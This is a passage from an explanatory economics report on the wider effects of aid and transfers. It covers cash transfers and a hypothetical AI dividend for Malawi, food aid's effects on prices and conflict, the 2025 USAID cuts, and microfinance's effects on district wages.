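The extra sales also raised tax revenue, which greatly reduces the programme's net cost. Gerard and colleagues calculate how much the transfers were worth to people for each dollar of net cost to the government. The figure is about 0.75 if effects on the wider economy are left out, partly because a quarter of the extra money went to families who had changed their behaviour or their reported income to qualify. Counting the additional tax revenue alone more than doubles the figure. It rises to 2.5 when gains from idle labour and from sales at prices above cost are also included.

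Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied whole Brazilian states from 2004 to 2019. Their method relies on national expansions reaching some states far more than others. When the programme grows by 1% of Brazil's GDP, payments rise by about 6% of state GDP in the poorest north-eastern states and by less than 1% in the richer south. They found that a state receiving extra transfers worth 1% of its GDP grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more than other states.

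The two studies have different results on jobs. In the July 2026 revision of the state study, informal employment rises, formal employment does not, and total employment hardly changes, so the extra output comes from higher productivity. The 2023 version by Mendes and colleagues reported gains in both formal and informal jobs. Gerard and colleagues, who studied a single reform, found a clear rise in formal jobs. The evidence that local sales and output rise is therefore much firmer than any forecast of employment.

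Neither study measured the effect on Brazil as a whole. Both compare one part of the country with another, so any effect of central bank policy or federal taxes that is the same everywhere cancels out. Suppose the transfers raise output by one point in a poor state, and the taxes that pay for them lower output by one point in a rich state of equal size. The poor state has grown two points more than the rich one, but the country has not grown. The World Bank's *Revisiting graduation from social assistance* gives a lower short-run multiplier of 0.5 to 1.5 from macroeconomic studies of Bolsa Família.

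In 2012 the government expanded the programme by topping up the poorest families' incomes to the extreme-poverty line, which had other side effects that matter for the budget. In *Cash Transfers and Productive Inclusion*, Best, Lobel and Neto (2026) found that employment among eligible people rose by about 5%, even though a family lost a unit of top-up for every unit it earned. Deaths in their households fell by 14%, and the cost of treating them in public hospitals fell by 15%. Their explanation is that people who can afford food and medicine are more able to work.

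### Alaska's dividend and Iran's payments

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. The amount varies, and was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015. Because nearly everyone receives the dividend, there is no comparison group inside the state. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) used a method called synthetic control, comparing Alaska after the payments began with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before 1982.

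Jones and Marinescu's main estimate is that the dividend raised the share of Alaskans in work by 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Studies of lottery winners suggest that people work less when they have money coming in anyway, and that the dividend should have cut the share by 1.7 points. Recipients' spending should have added back about 1.0 point. The share of Alaskans in part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17%. Some people probably cut their hours, but others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

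The evidence on prices is weak. In *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (2022), Jones and Marinescu applied the same method and found hints of price rises, but no mix of other states closely matched Alaska's inflation before the dividend began. And because Alaska uses the US dollar, its experience can't show how a dividend affects a country's own currency.

Iran's programme was far larger. In 2011 the government began monthly payments to more than 70 million people, worth 28% of the median household's income per person. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, compared households whose payment was large relative to their earlier income with those whose payment was small, and also used differences in when families started receiving it. They found no evidence that people worked less, except among the young, who had weak ties to the labour market.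 They also found that service workers seem to have increased their hours, perhaps because some of them put the cash into their businesses.

Iran's payments compensated people for the removal of energy subsidies, so the money came from higher fuel prices rather than a tax on work. *Do cash transfers make poor work less*, published by the IGC, argues that this matters for the result, because a tax on earnings would have given people a reason to work less, while higher energy prices arguably reduce waste. The study cannot isolate the cash's effect on inflation or the exchange rate, because energy became more expensive for everyone at the same time and international sanctions tightened soon afterwards.

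### Why rich countries may be different

Large effects on household spending in rich countries have sometimes not shown up in the national accounts. In *The Micro and Macro Effects of Government Household Transfers*, Ramey (2026) re-examines the 2008 tax rebates, when the US government sent out $100 billion in cheques averaging $1,000. One household study had estimated that recipients spent 70 to 90 cents of each dollar, including about 36 cents on new vehicles. This would imply that, without the rebates, vehicle sales would have fallen by 85% that summer and recovered in September, the month when the bank Lehman Brothers failed. Ramey considers this completely implausible. She and two colleagues found that car prices rose when the cheques arrived, so some buyers who were not short of money put off their purchases, which partly offset the recipients' extra ones.

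Singapore's payments in 2011 had a similar result. Bank records showed that recipients spent 80 cents of every dollar within ten months, but Ramey found no effect on national consumption. Recipients apparently spent some of the money in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Ramey also reports a trial in Seoul with more than 5,000 households. It guaranteed a minimum income and withdrew half of each extra won that a family earned. Employment fell by about 12% and earnings by about 25%. The Korean researchers put these responses into a model of the whole economy. They made a preliminary estimate that a national scheme would lower GDP by 13%, largely because people would work less and the country would accumulate less capital. This design discourages work more than a flat dividend, which people keep when they earn more. The estimate also assumes that the country still depends on people's work for most of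 its output, which might no longer be true when an AI dividend arrives.

### Who pays for an AI dividend

Nobody yet pays a whole country out of AI profits, and the existing proposals differ mainly in where the money would come from. Dennis and colleagues list options including cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global AI development fund, and say the money could come from either company profits or tax revenue. Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at the UN Secretary-General's Innovation Lab, reviewed similar ideas for the Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with how AI's wealth is shared. These ideas range from commitments to share profits or equity to global dividends. She thinks some redistribution may be necessary but doubts it would be enough, because it depends on powerful companies or states continuing to share when they no longer need the recipients' work.

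The commitments in 2026 are narrower than payments to a whole country. Anthropic's planned fund might pay particular populations directly, and Elon Musk has pledged SpaceX shares for American children.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty* (2026) estimates that targeted payments could cut extreme poverty to about 1% of the world's population for $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. Although that global cost looks manageable, the payments could be very large relative to a recipient country's economy. The estimate leaves out any effect of the payments on output, prices or exchange rates, though the authors warn that international transfers on this scale could have substantial macroeconomic effects.

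The source of the money determines who has to spend less so that recipients can spend more:

| Source | Who gives something up | Likely effect on the recipients' currency | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift from abroad | Foreign donors | Rises | GiveDirectly in Kenya and Malawi |
| Tax at home | Taxpayers | Small | Bolsa Família |
| Ending a subsidy | Buyers of the subsidised good | Small | Iran |
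| Newly created money | Anyone holding cash, if prices rise | Falls | None of the cases above |
| Profits earned abroad and paid from a fund | Foreign customers | Rises, but slowly if the fund saves abroad | Alaska's oil fund, though Alaska has no currency of its own |

Newly created money is the riskiest source of funding in a poor country. Printing kwacha doesn't give the government any more dollars, so when recipients want imported fuel and fertiliser, importers bid for the same few dollars and the kwacha falls. If shops and workshops have idle capacity, some of the money will still raise output, but once that capacity runs out, the programme only moves purchasing power from people with cash savings to the recipients.

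A dividend paid from AI profits earned abroad resembles a foreign gift, with two complications. First, if people in the receiving country also buy the company's services, some of the dividend is their own money coming back. A country that pays an AI company $4 per person and receives a dividend of $10 per person gains $6 of foreign currency per person, and only that $6 puts upward pressure on the exchange rate. Second, if AI takes over work that the country used to sell abroad, such as call centres or bookkeeping, the dividend may only replace the lost export income. The currency may then not rise, but the people who lost their jobs may not be the ones the dividend helps most.

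### $550 for every adult in Malawi

Suppose an AI company decided to give every Malawian adult what each adult in Khongoni received. Malawi has about 21 million people. In the Chiradzulu survey that Buera, Shin and Singh (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Large-Scale Cash Transfers*, draw on, the average household has 3.97 members, of whom 2.18 are adults. If the whole country is like that, there are about 11.5 million adults, and the total is

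11.5 million × $550 ≈ $6.3 billion

Malawi's GDP is about $13 billion, so the gift equals 49% of a year's output. If only half of Malawians are adults, the share is 44%. The programme would be more than a hundred times the size of Khongoni's. It would use more than a third of the $17 billion that the new pools of AI philanthropy might pay out each year.

The rounds-of-spending formula from the Kenyan trial shows why the village result cannot simply be applied to a whole country. If Malawians spent 70 cents of every extra dollar on Malawian goods and 30 cents on imports, and the country had unlimited idle capacity, each round of spending would use some of the dollars for imports until all $6.3 billion had gone. The exchange rate would not need to change. By then output would have risen by 0.7 / 0.3 times the gift, or nearly $15 billion, more than doubling the economy. No country can do that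 in a year or two, and Malawi would find it especially hard. In Chiradzulu, the food that families grow for themselves makes up 63% of household earnings on average, and extra demand does not make crops grow faster.

Even with a multiplier of one, as in the small-scale version of the Malawi model, GDP would rise by half. Once businesses could not produce any more, the rest of the adjustment would have to come through a stronger kwacha, higher local prices and fewer exports. Malawians would still be much richer for a while, since the dollars would pay for many imports, but tobacco growers would be less competitive just as the money ran out.

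Paying more slowly changes the sums a great deal:

| Way of paying | Each adult receives | Cost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one year | $550 once | $6.3 billion | 49% |
| Over ten years | $55 a year | $630 million | 4.9% |
| Invest abroad and pay out a 5% return | About $27 a year, indefinitely | $320 million | 2.4% |

Relative to the economy, the ten-year version is still eight times as large as Bolsa Família was in Brazil. The last row resembles Alaska's arrangement, in which a fund holds the capital and a formula based on five years of returns smooths the dividend. Only the yearly payout enters the country, so exporters have time to adjust.

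Paying districts one at a time would help local shops restock but do little for exporters if the yearly total stayed the same, because the exchange rate depends on how many dollars enter the whole country. Delay also does harm, since in Kenya the cash saved infants' lives only when it arrived around the time of birth. A payment of $27 a year would not cover much rest or a hospital delivery.

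## Does free food hurt local farmers or prolong wars?

Cash aid lets people buy more from local sellers. Free food also makes people better off, but it adds to the food supply, so local farmers and shopkeepers can lose customers. In 1960 the economist Theodore Schultz suggested that surplus American grain might depress food prices in the countries that received it, and researchers have been testing the idea ever since. Recent studies in Africa mostly find small price falls, although some large or badly designed shipments did real damage. It is still unknown whether food aid also prolongs civil wars, despite a prominent study that appeared to show it does.

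### Why free food lowers prices

Suppose the families in a village buy 1,000 kg of maize a month from local farmers and traders. An aid agency then brings in 300 kg and gives it to them. This makes the families richer by the value of that maize, so they eat a little more, say 1,050 kg in all, and buy only 750 kg of it. Local sellers lose a quarter of their sales and cut their prices to get rid of the unsold maize.

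The lower price helps everyone who buys maize, including families who got none of the free food, and hurts anyone who sells it. The long-run worry is that farmers will then plant less, leaving the village more dependent on the next delivery.

The price falls less where traders can cheaply carry unsold maize to another town, or where the free food goes to people who could not have bought any. If all 300 kg went to destitute families, local sellers would keep nearly all their customers.

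### Food boxes and cash in Mexico

The best experiment on this comes from a Mexican government programme that began in late 2003. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, studied 208 poor villages in southern Mexico. A lottery determined whether poor households in each village got a monthly box of food (half of the villages), cash (a quarter) or nothing (a quarter). About 89% of households qualified.

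The box held staples such as corn flour, rice, beans and vegetable oil, which would have cost about 206 pesos, or $20, in local shops. The cash was only 150 pesos, because officials based it on their own wholesale costs. The box and the cash were still worth about the same to a family. Cunha and colleagues estimate that households would have bought 116 pesos' worth of the food anyway, and they assume that the rest was worth about 30 pesos to them.

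In villages where the government delivered boxes of food, the foods in them cost 3.7% less than in villages that got nothing. Where it paid cash, prices rose by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The price gap between food and cash villages persisted in villages that had been in the programme for up to 22 months, so shopkeepers had not adjusted enough to close it.

The gap was about 5% in the poorer, smaller and more remote half of the villages. In the other half it was about 2.5%, which could be chance. Cunha and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. The gap was 6.3% in villages whose prices moved independently of Mexico City's and almost zero in the others. It was 5.5% where local shops seemed able to set their own prices and zero where they did not.

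A simple model explains why competition matters. If N shops sell the same food, each pays c per unit for its stock, and d measures how strong demand is, the price is

p = (d + Nc) / (N + 1)

Suppose shops pay 10 pesos for a unit of food and no one will buy it above 20 pesos. A shop with no competitors charges 15 pesos. If free food lowers the most anyone will pay to 18 pesos, the shop charges 14, about 7% less. Four competing shops would lower their price by only about 3%, from 12 pesos to 11.60, because competition has already pushed it close to what they pay. So where one shopkeeper has been overcharging a remote village, part of what he loses to free food is excess profit, and the village as a whole may gain.

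In the less developed villages, a family that only buys food gained an estimated 28 pesos a month from getting boxes instead of cash, because prices were lower. That would add 14% to the value of the aid, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could easily be zero. Across all the villages, the price changes made little difference to what families could afford.

The trial is less informative about farmers. The boxes held packaged goods that nobody in the villages made, so shopkeepers were the most exposed. Farm profits rose by 186 pesos a year in the cash villages and 144 in the food villages, a difference that could be due to chance. The profit data were also poor. The question matters more in Africa, where aid agencies often hand out the same grain that local farmers grow.

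### How much grain is too much

Ethiopia has received food aid for decades. In *Food aid, food prices and producer disincentives in Ethiopia*, Tadesse and Shively (2009) studied monthly prices of three crops in three markets from 1996 to 2006. They found that food aid shipments lowered the prices of internationally traded crops the following year. Shipments below 10% of the country's own production appeared harmless, while larger ones showed signs of disrupting local markets.

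Small shipments might do no harm because a country that already buys grain abroad can import less when aid arrives, so the total supply hardly changes. Once aid exceeds those imports, the extra grain competes with local harvests. Ethiopia's food aid has ranged from 5% to 18% of its cereal production, both below and above the 10% mark (Arega and Shively, 2019, *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia*). But Tadesse and Shively studied only three markets and had to estimate monthly deliveries from annual totals, so their threshold is better treated as a warning level than as a precise limit, and it may differ in other countries. They suggest adjusting shipments to the size of the local harvest.

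Arega and Shively had better records, covering monthly deliveries to 37 Ethiopian zones from 2007 to 2010. They found that food aid had either no detectable link with the prices farmers received or a weak negative one. The season affected prices much more.

Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme gives more than seven million rural people food or cash, mostly in return for public works. *The impact of large-scale social protection interventions on grain prices* (Hoddinott, Stifel and colleagues, 2018) compares these payments with grain prices in 233 localities during 2015. The payments were not assigned at random, but officials set each district's food and cash allocations before the year began, so price changes during the year could not have influenced them.

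Cash payments had no effect on prices. Each extra kilogram of free maize per household per month lowered grain prices by about 1.3%, but the average household in these localities got only a tenth of a kilogram. Free wheat was far more common and had no clear effect on grain prices overall, though it lowered the price of maize. In markets more than 40 km from a sizeable town, the average food payment lowered prices by 1.2%.

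Hoddinott and colleagues call these effects trivially small, and they are right about the programme as it ran in 2015. But if the rate found for maize held for larger deliveries, 10 kg per household would lower grain prices by about 13%.

Malawi's response to a second failed harvest in 2016 was much bigger. Almost 40% of the population received food, cash or both, at a cost of about $287 million. Baulch, Gondwe and Chafuwa (2018) followed daily maize prices in ten major markets and found almost no effect from food or cash. Prices stayed flat for most of the year and then fell in the months before the next harvest, when they normally rise.

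To explain this, Baulch and colleagues draw on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between food that people grow and food that they buy. A family with a failed crop and no money cannot buy food, so feeding it takes no sale away from a trader. This explains the result for food aid better than the result for cash, which should have let hungry families buy food. The study also covers only major markets, and the Mexican and Ethiopian results both suggest that effects are largest in remote ones.

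Mozambique is the clearest case of harm. Arega and Shively cite a 1996 study by Tschirley and colleagues, which found that donors had supplied yellow maize for less than the cost of importing it. This discouraged farmers and traders from investing in white maize, the local crop. Cheap grain on open sale reaches people who can afford to buy from farmers, whereas relief for the destitute mostly does not.

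Lower prices also help many poor people. Levinsohn and McMillan (2007), as summarised by Arega and Shively, found that poor Ethiopian households gained most because they were more often buyers of wheat than sellers. The benefit depends on farmers continuing to plant, and a study of one year's prices can't show whether they do.

### Buying the food nearby

An agency can avoid much of the harm by buying the food from local farmers. Handing it out still takes customers away from those farmers, but the agency is now a customer too. In the village that buys 1,000 kg of maize a month, the options compare as follows.

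| What the agency does | Maize that local sellers can sell at the old price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 kg |
| Gives cash worth 300 kg of maize | 1,050 kg |
| Gives away 300 kg from abroad | 750 kg |
| Sells 300 kg from abroad in the village | 700 kg |
| Buys 300 kg from local sellers and gives it away | 1,050 kg |

Buying locally has the same effect on sellers as giving cash, with the same risk of higher prices. The fourth option is the worst for sellers, because the agency competes with them directly and nobody in the village gets anything free. Aid workers call this practice monetisation, and the American government has long supported it by shipping food abroad for charities or governments to sell.

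An agency usually buys food in a district with a good harvest and hands it out in a hungry one. Farmers in the first district gain and people who buy food there pay more, while sellers in the second still lose customers. The best test of local buying, by Garg and colleagues (2013), covered seven countries. According to Arega and Shively, it found no significant link between local purchases or handouts and either the level or the volatility of prices. But the projects were small and short, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an agency buys a tenth of a country's harvest.

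The same sums apply to anything that a distributor gives away where people already sell it, including AI advice.

### Does food aid prolong wars?

Armed groups do steal food aid. In Somalia in the early 1990s, they looted or confiscated between 20% and 80% of shipments and traded some of the food for weapons in Ethiopia. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, extremist leaders taxed the refugees in camps near Goma and used the proceeds to rebuild their militia. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) collects both accounts, along with many others.

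Food aid could also make wars less likely. Hungry people have more reason to fight, and people with enough to eat and a job have more to lose. *Food Aid and Violent Conflict* (Koppenberg, Mishra and Hirsch, 2023) lists several ways food aid can raise the risk of conflict and several ways it can lower it, so theory alone can't settle the question.

Simple comparisons cannot settle the question either, because the United States deliberately sends food to countries at war. Nunn and Qian needed changes in food aid that were unrelated to events in the countries receiving it, so they used changes caused by American weather. The US government buys wheat from American farmers at a set price to keep farm prices steady. After a good harvest it has a surplus, and it ships much of that abroad as aid the following year.

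Nunn and Qian studied 125 countries from 1971 to 2006 and counted a civil conflict in any year when fighting killed at least 25 people. They compared countries that received American food aid in most years with countries that rarely did. If food aid fuels conflict, then conflict should increase after good American harvests in the regular recipients but not in the others.

Their estimates work out as follows. When American farmers grow an extra million tonnes of wheat, a country that receives food aid every year gets about 3,580 tonnes more of it in the following year. Its chance of being in a civil conflict rises by 0.91 percentage points. If the extra food is the only reason, the effect is

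0.91 / 3.58 ≈ 0.25 percentage points per 1,000 tonnes

The average country in the study received about 27,600 tonnes a year and had a 17.6% chance of civil conflict. Sending it 10% more food would raise that chance by 0.70 percentage points. Food aid seemed to make existing conflicts last longer, with little effect on whether new ones started. As a check, Nunn and Qian repeated the test with ten crops that the US never sent as aid, such as oranges and lettuce, and none predicted conflict the way wheat did.

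### The cassette tape test

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, point out that the 36 years are not 36 independent tests, because conflict in the developing world, American wheat production and American food aid all rose and then fell over the period. Things that rise and fall together look related whether or not one causes the other.

To demonstrate this, they replaced American wheat output with worldwide sales of music cassettes, which rose and fell in the same pattern. In a simpler version of the test, which did not separate regular recipients from the rest, cassette sales also seemed to show that food aid causes conflict, and the result was even more precise than the one based on wheat.

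The error biases the estimate towards finding that food aid causes war. Suppose that food aid has no effect on war, that the United States sends an extra 100,000 tonnes to any country at war, and that wars happen by coincidence to be one percentage point more common after good harvests. Average food aid after good harvests is then higher by 1% of 100,000 tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes. Dividing the increase in war by the increase in aid gives an apparent effect of one percentage point per 1,000 tonnes, although the true effect is zero.

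Comparing regular with occasional recipients does not remove the problem, because conflict rose and fell mainly among the regular recipients. Christian and Barrett generated 1,000 random series that drift up and down like wheat harvests but have no connection with food aid. Even with that comparison, about three quarters of them made food aid appear to increase conflict. The test with oranges and lettuce does not rule out coincidence, because even if the link with wheat were coincidental, a crop that did not happen to rise and fall with the wars would fail to predict them.

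Christian and Barrett repeated the simpler test using year-to-year changes, which removes most of the shared rise and fall. The estimated effect of food aid became negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They do not conclude that food aid is harmless, and a test based on yearly changes could miss an effect that builds up slowly.

Later work has not resolved the dispute. Mary and Mishra (2020) found that food aid makes conflicts rarer and shorter. Koppenberg and colleagues, whose review includes that study, judge that no study on either side has isolated the effect convincingly. Research on development aid and violence more broadly has the same weakness. Christian and Barrett cite a review that identified 9,413 relevant studies, of which only 19 had a plausible way of separating cause from coincidence.

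The theft of aid by armed groups is well documented, and an agency planning a delivery through contested territory should expect it. It is unknown whether food aid lengthens or shortens wars on average, or by how much. Nunn and Qian's 0.70-point estimate should not be used for forecasting.

### The sudden stop of 2025

On 28 January 2025 the US State Department ordered a halt to American-funded aid work around the world. The government then shut down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most of it. Total aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025 after inflation, the largest annual drop on record, according to *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026). That figure includes health care and farming projects as well as food.

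The USAID shutdown caused a large change in aid that did not result from events in the receiving countries. Several teams have therefore used it to study violence in Africa, where the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records attacks and deaths as they happen. One team compared 870 regions from March 2024 to November 2025. Harris Public Policy, the University of Chicago school where one of the researchers works, announced in *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* that conflict rose by 12.3% in the regions that had relied most on USAID. Spill's *Do aid cuts fuel violent conflict in Africa*, the researchers' own summary, reports a rise of 3.1 percentage points in the probability of conflict, relative to places that had received nothing from USAID.

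Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026) compared whole countries month by month, according to how much they had depended on American money. The Center for Global Development repeated and extended their analysis, and found about 5% more armed conflict events across Africa and about 5% more deaths in the fighting, or roughly 1,000 over 2025.

These estimates assume that the regions most dependent on American aid would otherwise have followed the same trend as other regions. That may be false, because jihadist groups became more active in parts of Africa over the same period. If they grew fastest in places that received a lot of aid, the increase would be wrongly attributed to the cuts. Still, the separate teams used different comparisons and all found an increase.

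Nunn and Qian's estimate implies that the cuts should have reduced the fighting, but a sudden stop does more than reverse a gradual increase. Newsday reports that this one interrupted contracts, staffing and the purchase of supplies. Koppenberg and colleagues describe how unstable aid can also start conflicts. Some governments use aid money to keep potential rebels content, and they lose the means to do so when a donor leaves. The danger is greatest when a country depends on one or a few donors. According to Defense One's *USAID's abrupt shutdown increased violence in Africa, study shows* (2026), well-planned reductions do not motivate armed groups in the same way. That difference cannot be tested directly with the 2025 data, because nearly everyone lost the aid at once.

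The cuts affected other aid as well as food, but food seems to have mattered. The economist Sabatini used satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity, and ratings of food insecurity. He attributes the effects on both measures to cuts in emergency relief and food assistance, and the effect on lights also to cuts in programmes such as farming support.

The much larger death tolls in news reports come from models. *DOGE Cuts Unleashed a Deadly Wave of Violence Across Africa, Study Finds*, a beSpacific blog post quoting press coverage, cites an estimate that the collapse of USAID may already have caused 762,000 preventable deaths, 500,000 of them among children, and a projection of more than nine million by 2030. Such models typically apply estimates of how many lives a service saves to the services that lost funding. If another donor or a health ministry steps in,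 the true number is lower than the model's estimate.

The figure of roughly 1,000 deaths in fighting is also an estimate, since nobody can say which killings the cuts caused, but it is based on deaths that observers recorded. Deaths from hunger or untreated illness often go unrecorded in places without a clinic, and measuring them may take a census of births and deaths like the one in Siaya.

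## What did microfinance do to whole districts?

Microfinance consists mostly of small loans to poor people who have nothing to pledge as security. Borrowers repay with interest, so a loan makes a family richer only if the family can earn more with the money than the loan costs. Supporters hoped that millions of families would use these loans to start businesses and escape poverty. The United Nations declared 2005 the International Year of Microcredit. Lenders reported 155 million clients in 2010, up from 13 million in 1997, although part of the increase came from more lenders reporting.

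Trials found only modest gains for borrowers. The effects on everyone else became much clearer after October 2010, when lending shrank abruptly in many Indian districts and wages there fell.

### Six trials, modest gains

*Taking Stock of the Evidence on Microfinancial Interventions* (Buera, Kaboski and Shin, 2020) sets out side by side the results of randomized microcredit trials in six countries, which an economics journal published together in 2015. In five of the countries, researchers randomly chose which places a lender would enter and compared them with places it stayed out of. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, they randomized loans among individual applicants whom the lender would normally have turned down.

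| Country | Yearly interest | Take-up of loans | Business profits | Household spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 27% | 50–57% | No clear change | Up 11% |
| Morocco | 15% | 13 points more households borrowed | Up 40%, marginally significant | No clear change |
| Ethiopia | 12% | 25 points more households borrowed | Up 68%, could be chance | Not measured |
| India (Hyderabad) | 24% | 17% | Up 57%, could be chance | No clear change |
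| Mexico | 110% | 19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 22% | 99%, by design | Up 34%, could be chance | Down 16%, could be chance |

The loans reached people, and total borrowing rose by about two thirds in Mongolia, Morocco and Hyderabad and nearly tripled in Ethiopia. Some families started or expanded businesses. But household spending clearly rose only in Mongolia, and the loans did not transform incomes in any country.

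Low take-up is one reason so many of the profit figures could be due to chance. Suppose 17 of every 100 households borrow and each earns 1,000 rupees more as a result. The average gain across all households is then only 170 rupees, which is hard to detect when incomes vary by thousands. The gains also went mostly to a few people. In Hyderabad, those who already ran a business benefited most.

### Why the trials could miss effects on wages

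Microfinance may raise wages if new businesses hire workers or borrowers spend their loans on builders and tailors, because employers then have to compete for labour. But in a city like Hyderabad, a labourer can live in a neighbourhood without the lender and work in one with it, so any rise in wages would reach the control group too. The rise would also be small, because the new lending in Hyderabad came to only about a tenth of a person's yearly spending.

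The timing of follow-up studies matters too, because people usually spend a loan soon after they get it. Researchers tend to return a year or more later, when they expect business profits to have grown. By then the builder has finished the roof and the borrower is making repayments.

Researchers in Mexico and Morocco looked for effects on people unlikely to borrow and found none. But Kaboski and Townsend estimated that a Thai government programme raised wages by about 7%. The programme gave every village one million baht to set up a lending fund, regardless of its size, so the money equalled more than 25% of yearly income in the smallest village and less than 0.2% in the largest. Kaboski and Townsend used that difference to measure the effects. Credit can therefore raise wages when there is enough of it relative to the local economy.

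### A model in which everyone can borrow

*The Macroeconomics of Microfinance* (Buera, Kaboski and Shin, 2012) uses a model economy to study what happens when a whole country can borrow. People in the model differ in wealth and business talent, and each year they choose between running a business and working for a wage. Banks lend only against collateral, so a talented person without savings can't borrow enough to start or expand a business. Microfinance then guarantees everyone a loan up to a fixed limit.

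If wages and interest rates stay as they were, loans of up to one and a half years' wages raise the number of business owners by 77% and output by 30% in the long run. Many of the new owners are not very good at business, so the economy produces slightly less from each unit of capital and labour.

Those figures assume that the new firms can hire as many workers as they like at the old wage. In a whole country they can't, because every worker who opens a shop leaves the labour market and may start looking for staff. The full model therefore runs as follows:

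1. Guaranteed loans lead more people to open small firms.
2. The firms want more workers while fewer people are looking for jobs, so wages rise.
3. Higher wages drive out the weakest firms, and capital moves to better ones, which raises productivity.
4. Higher wages also transfer income from successful business owners to workers and small owners, who save less of it.
5. With less saving, the country builds up less capital, which offsets much of the gain in productivity.

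The fourth step is the least obvious. Talented owners in the model save heavily because they can use their savings as collateral to expand their firms. Suppose an owner saves 30 of every extra 100 rupees and a worker saves 5. If higher wages move 100 rupees from the owner to his workers, national saving falls by 25 rupees.

| Long-run change | Wages and interest rates fixed | Wages and interest rates adjust |
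|---|---|---|
| Business owners | +77% | +26% |
| Wages | None | +5% |
| Productivity | Falls slightly | +4% |
| Capital in use | Rises | −6% |
| Output | +30% | Under +2% |
| Consumption | +10% | +3% |

In the partial-equilibrium calculation, productivity falls and capital rises. In the general-equilibrium calculation, productivity rises by 4% and capital falls by 6%. Output rises in both, but nearly all of the gain disappears in general equilibrium. Capital earns about 30% of income, so the 6% fall in capital takes roughly 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points off the 4-point productivity gain, leaving output up by about 2%.

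The output figure doesn't show how unevenly the gains are spread. People with almost no wealth gain the equivalent of 8% more consumption for life, about twice as much as they would if wages stayed fixed. People with no talent for business, who never borrow, gain about 6% through higher wages. The most able and wealthy owners lose because labour and capital cost them more.

The model's results are less settled on how much the poor gain relative to the rich, which depends on interest rates. The published version, *The Macroeconomics of Microfinance* (Buera, Kaboski and Shin, 2021), again finds that microfinance has little effect on income per head but benefits most people. It adds that higher interest rates shift some of the gains towards the rich, who own the savings.

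A variant of the 2012 model gives a worse outcome for places with few jobs. In this variant, some people have to run a business because they can't find work, and small guaranteed loans let them and others stop saving. With loans of one and a half years' wages, capital falls by 18%, and output and wages end up lower than without microfinance.

Buera and colleagues checked the short-run version of the model against the Hyderabad trial and the Thai programme. The model matched the amount of borrowing, but it produced too many new businesses and raised consumption by only 1%, against 15% in Thailand. The main reason is that everybody in the model borrows for business, whereas many real borrowers use the money to buy food, repair a house or pay for a wedding. The model also assumes that everybody repays, but nearly all borrowers in Andhra Pradesh stopped repaying.

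### Why Andhra Pradesh stopped the lenders

Microfinance had become a big and profitable business in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. In August 2010 SKS, a lender based there, raised $350 million by selling shares, and investors applied for 13 times as many as were on offer. Critics asked whether anyone should make such profits from the poor. India had no registry of microloans, so lenders had no central record of what a family already owed other lenders.

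Loan officers, mostly men, travelled to villages to collect repayments from groups of mostly female borrowers, and stories of intimidation were common. In the months before the state acted, the press reported a series of farmer suicides and linked them to microfinance debt. *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (Breza and Kinnan, 2018) cites analyses of the farmers' family finances that do not identify microfinance as the main cause.

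Politics mattered as well. The state government ran a rival programme of self-help groups, in which women save together and lend to one another, and had used it to win rural support. On 15 October 2010 the government issued an emergency ordinance, accusing the lenders of charging extortionate interest, collecting debts by coercion and exploiting the self-help groups. Lenders had to stop work in each district until they had registered there, and could no longer lend to members of self-help groups. The ordinance capped interest at 100% a year, far above the roughly 30% that microlenders charged, and did not apply to moneylenders. According to Breza and Kinnan, many policymakers and academics now think that politics and a wish to weaken a competitor were the main causes.

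Nearly all the lenders' borrowers in the state then defaulted. Indian banks, which had supplied most of the lenders' money, largely refused to make them new loans anywhere in the country. The total owed to Indian microlenders fell by about a fifth, or more than $1 billion.

### What happened to wages in other states

The effect of losing credit is hard to measure in Andhra Pradesh, because families there lost their lenders and escaped their debts at the same time. Breza and Kinnan instead studied districts in other states, where borrowers kept repaying but some lenders had run out of money. A lender with many loans in Andhra Pradesh had to cut lending everywhere, while one that had never worked there could keep lending much as before.

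They measured each district's exposure to the crisis as

exposure = Σ (lender's share of the district's microloans × share of that lender's loans that were in Andhra Pradesh)

Suppose one lender makes three quarters of the loans in a district and has 40% of its business in Andhra Pradesh. A second lender, with no business in Andhra Pradesh, makes the rest. The district's exposure is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.30. The researchers combined records from 25 lenders with national household surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012. They compared changes in more and less exposed districts that had started with similar amounts of microcredit.

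Without the crisis, the exposed districts would probably have followed the same path as the others. Wages, earnings and consumption had moved together in both groups before it. In the exposed districts, lenders with no loans in Andhra Pradesh did not cut back, so the fall in lending did not come from a local slump that made people stop borrowing. Leaving out the districts that border Andhra Pradesh made little difference to the results.

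The table compares districts where at least one lender had loans in Andhra Pradesh with the rest.

| Per rural household, unless stated | Change in exposed districts | Level in unexposed districts |
|---|---|---|
| Microcredit outstanding | −1,297 rupees | 2,395 rupees |
| Daily wage for casual work, per worker | −6.4 rupees | 153 rupees |
| Paid casual work per week | Nearly half a day less | 3.5 days |
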